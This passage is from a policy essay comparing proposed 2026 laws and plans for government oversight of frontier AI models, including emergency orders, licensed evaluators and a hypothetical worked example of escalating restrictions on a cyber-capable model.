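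The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise those thresholds for computing, revenue or spending, but never lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach. But developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so the more likely problem is a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds, and only Congress could lower them to cover it. The bill is more flexible about methods. Officials would review the requirements for safety frameworks every year, and would have to revoke an evaluator's license if new technology had made its tests obsolete.

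One reason to start with a modest law is that it produces evidence for a better one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, says California's Senate Bill 53 is meant to do this. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. The report says that early choices, such as how much detail to require in a framework and how to sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages risk for years. It also says California still needs stronger evaluators, better information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

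That seems right, but the report's list also shows why an annual review may disappoint. If frameworks are vague and companies report few incidents, the Department of Technology will have little to base its recommendations on. Congress might also end the experiment early by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois, perhaps before anyone had learned much from them.

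### What a bad result would let a government do

Between July and December 2026, two bills, a company chief, a parliamentary committee and Microsoft each proposed an answer to this question.

| Proposal | Who would look for the danger | What the government could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed evaluators and the Commerce Department | Suspend or restrict the model at once, then defend the order at a hearing |
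| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | Ask a federal court to block the model |
| Commons committee, November | The British government, with a legal right of access | Restrict or halt deployment |
| Amodei's plan, November | Government agencies or evaluators they license | Block a release, or internal training and use |
| Microsoft, December | The government, before release | Apply measures in steps, up to limits on computing power |

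Anthropic's draft would give the government the least power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says officials could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That is close to the FRONTIER Act's definition, and the main difference is in the procedure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which would give no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' views. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.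 A sensible decision needs estimates of both harms, as in the cost-benefit rule used earlier.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect before the argument over it, while Anthropic's draft puts the argument first. In the earlier example of a two-month restriction, waiting 30 days for a court to decide would save about $250 million if the model was harmless and allow about $2.5 billion in harm if it was dangerous. Acting first is therefore better on average when the probability of danger is above the same 10%, and officials who go to court over an imminent catastrophe presumably think it is well above that. The calculation assumes that these officials are honest and competent, which a company in Anthropic's position might doubt after June.

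The two bills also start the 72-hour reporting period at different times. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when evaluators conclude that the risk is imminent. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft starts it when they complete the assessment. Under that draft, an evaluator who found something alarming on the second day of a month-long assessment could stay silent for another four weeks. Few would want to, but the developer pays the evaluator, and a rule should not depend on the evaluator's willingness to displease a client.

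The rules in Anthropic's draft bill would be hard to revise. Hashim notes that the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. It would also override state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim does like some provisions, including those on security and on models that escape containment. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised changes in response to criticism that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

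Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing and wants the government to have the power to block internal training as well as releases. Decisions would follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The strength of this power would depend on that process. It would resemble the leaked bill if officials had to win in court first, or the FRONTIER Act if they could act first and defend the decision afterwards.

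Britain's AISI is an excellent testing body, but it has no law to back it up. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, and also wants stronger safeguards for releases that can't be undone.

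A British power to halt deployment would achieve less than an American one. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Ministers could keep a dangerous model off the British market, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. A right to early access might be more useful to Britain than the power to stop models, because it would give hospitals time to prepare.

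Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) is the only one of the five built around a series of escalating responses. Legislation would authorize the steps in advance. They would begin with requests for information and more testing, move on to safeguards, monitoring and conditions on how companies deploy a model, and end, where necessary, with limits on access to computing power or "stronger public control". This approach suits evidence that arrives gradually, as it usually does. Microsoft doesn't specify in its summary which finding would trigger which step.

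Members of Congress have so far responded to incidents much faster than to test results. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, which came out within days of the July breaches. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models because of the same events, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). This is a form of revision, but its timing depends on accidents. Rules written hurriedly after one incident may also fit that incident better than the next.

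### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI companies are writing the rules for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that the concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when he proposed slowing it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay Karpf was answering, Amodei says Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of capture.

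Capture can mean rules so heavy that only rich companies can follow them, or rules so light that they protect companies from anything stricter. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the first worry, since only the largest developers would have to hire evaluators. Anthropic's leaked draft gives some support to the second. Hashim reads it as the work of a company protecting itself after an unpredictable government had targeted it. Amodei's November essay is harder to explain as self-protection, because its proposal would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Legislators can judge a proposal by its text, and a bill that gives officials no way to tighten it later is flawed whoever wrote it.

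Critics also object that a model kept off the market helps nobody, and they often add that a Chinese company may catch up in the meantime. According to Stanton, Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with strict export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to data centers, and better protection against theft. This works only if the controls hold. Emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act also limit the losses, because they apply to one developer's models and the others could carry on. A law that slowed the whole industry would cause much larger losses and would need better evidence to justify it.

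Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some findings are dangerous to publish. The FRONTIER Act would let officials black out parts of a final order, but they would have to describe what they had removed and why. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. However, the bill doesn't require officials to publish provisional orders. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If a provisional order lasted that long, the public could end up learning only why officials had lifted it, and if it lapsed, they might not learn even that. Publishing a two-sentence notice of every provisional order would help and take little effort.

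The objection I would expect to matter most in practice is that the agencies are too weak.

The American testing center has about $10 million a year and no permanent director, yet the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules. Microsoft says governments needn't build this capacity from scratch, because they can use companies' existing standards and expertise while keeping the final decisions for themselves. But a regulator that learns everything from the companies may also come to think like them. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, says it is important to have AI expertise that AI companies don't own.

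Such people are scarce. By the time Carnegie published its report on California's law, one of the writers had moved to Anthropic and another to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Higher public salaries would help, and so would rules that require fewer, better decisions from officials. An agency with ten good testers could probably check whether an evaluator's work was sound, but it couldn't repeat all of that work for every new model.

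The politics are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority, but Cohen expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, another academic in Stanton's article, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

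### An illustration: three steps for one cyber finding

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are hypothetical. Officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Then three pieces of evidence arrive, one after another:

- The model passes a realistic test with active defenders. Allowing for possible faults in the test, the likelihood ratio is 6.
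- A second team gets the same result with its own network and tools. The ratio is 4, since the two tests may share some faults.
- Investigators confirm that criminals used the model to break into several well-defended companies. The ratio is 10.

Each piece of evidence justifies one more step. The table shows the costs and benefits that each step adds to those of the earlier steps.

| Evidence so far | Probability of danger | Added step | Added cost per month | Added harm prevented per month, if the danger is real | Worth taking above |
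|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 40% | Send risky hacking requests to a weaker model, warn defenders and order a second test | $40 million | $200 million | 20% |
| Replication | 73% | Limit the model to approved security teams | $250 million | $500 million | 50% |
| Attacks on real systems | 96% | Suspend the model, including the developer's own use of it | $400 million | $500 million | 80% |

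At 10%, none of the steps is justified. After one positive test, the first step is clearly justified, but limiting the model to security teams is not, because the test might have been faulty. The first step also pays for the second test, which shows whether to take further steps or reverse the first.

The steps should depend on the probability, because the evidence may not arrive in this order. If the criminal attacks came first, the probability would jump from 10% to about 53%, and officials should then take the first two steps together. A rule that required a laboratory test before any action would waste weeks.

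Suppose the second team can't reproduce the first result. If its test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 40% to about 14%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the first step is no longer justified.

A rule for stepping back down could have three parts:

- Officials lift a step when the probability is at least five percentage points below the line for taking it. Without this gap, a small change in the estimate could switch a restriction on and off every month.
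- They also lift a step if it no longer prevents enough harm to justify its cost, whatever the probability.
- Every step ends after 90 days unless officials renew it on current evidence.

In this example, 14% is just low enough to lift the first step. The second part of the rule will probably matter more often, because models don't lose abilities. Usually the conditions around them change instead. Suppose the developer builds new safeguards that would stop 60% of the attacks even if anyone could use the model. Limiting it to security teams would then prevent only $200 million of harm a month and still cost $250 million. Officials should lift that limit even if they are certain the model is dangerous, but an outside team should test the safeguards first, since the developer has an obvious interest in the result.

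### Why relaxing a rule is harder than tightening it

Evidence of danger is easier to get than evidence of safety. Officials at 73% who then see the model fail a test like the earlier hard one should drop only to about 58%, which isn't low enough to lift the second step. A pass would have taken them to nearly 99%.

Officials also get more blame for lifting a restriction too early than for keeping one too long. If an attack follows, everyone will know who approved the change, but researchers and businesses held back for a year by a needless restriction may never find out what they missed. Evaluators who earn fees from a rule, and companies that have already paid to comply with it, may also want to keep it.

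Company policies tend to loosen more easily than government rules, because the people who set them also pay for the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, narrowed a security standard about a week before it had to comply. Government rules therefore need procedures that make them easier to loosen, while company policies need checks on loosening, such as outside review of every change.

The FRONTIER Act provides for reviewing and lifting its emergency orders as circumstances change. The Secretary may impose an order but must lift it once its stated conditions are met or the risk has passed, and must answer a developer's request within 14 days. A final order can continue past 90 days only if the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

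A suspended model causes no incidents, so by day 90 officials may lack the best evidence for renewing the suspension order, and they could easily mistake the absence of incidents for safety. They should arrange the renewal tests on the day they issue the order and make sure that evaluators keep access to the model during the suspension.
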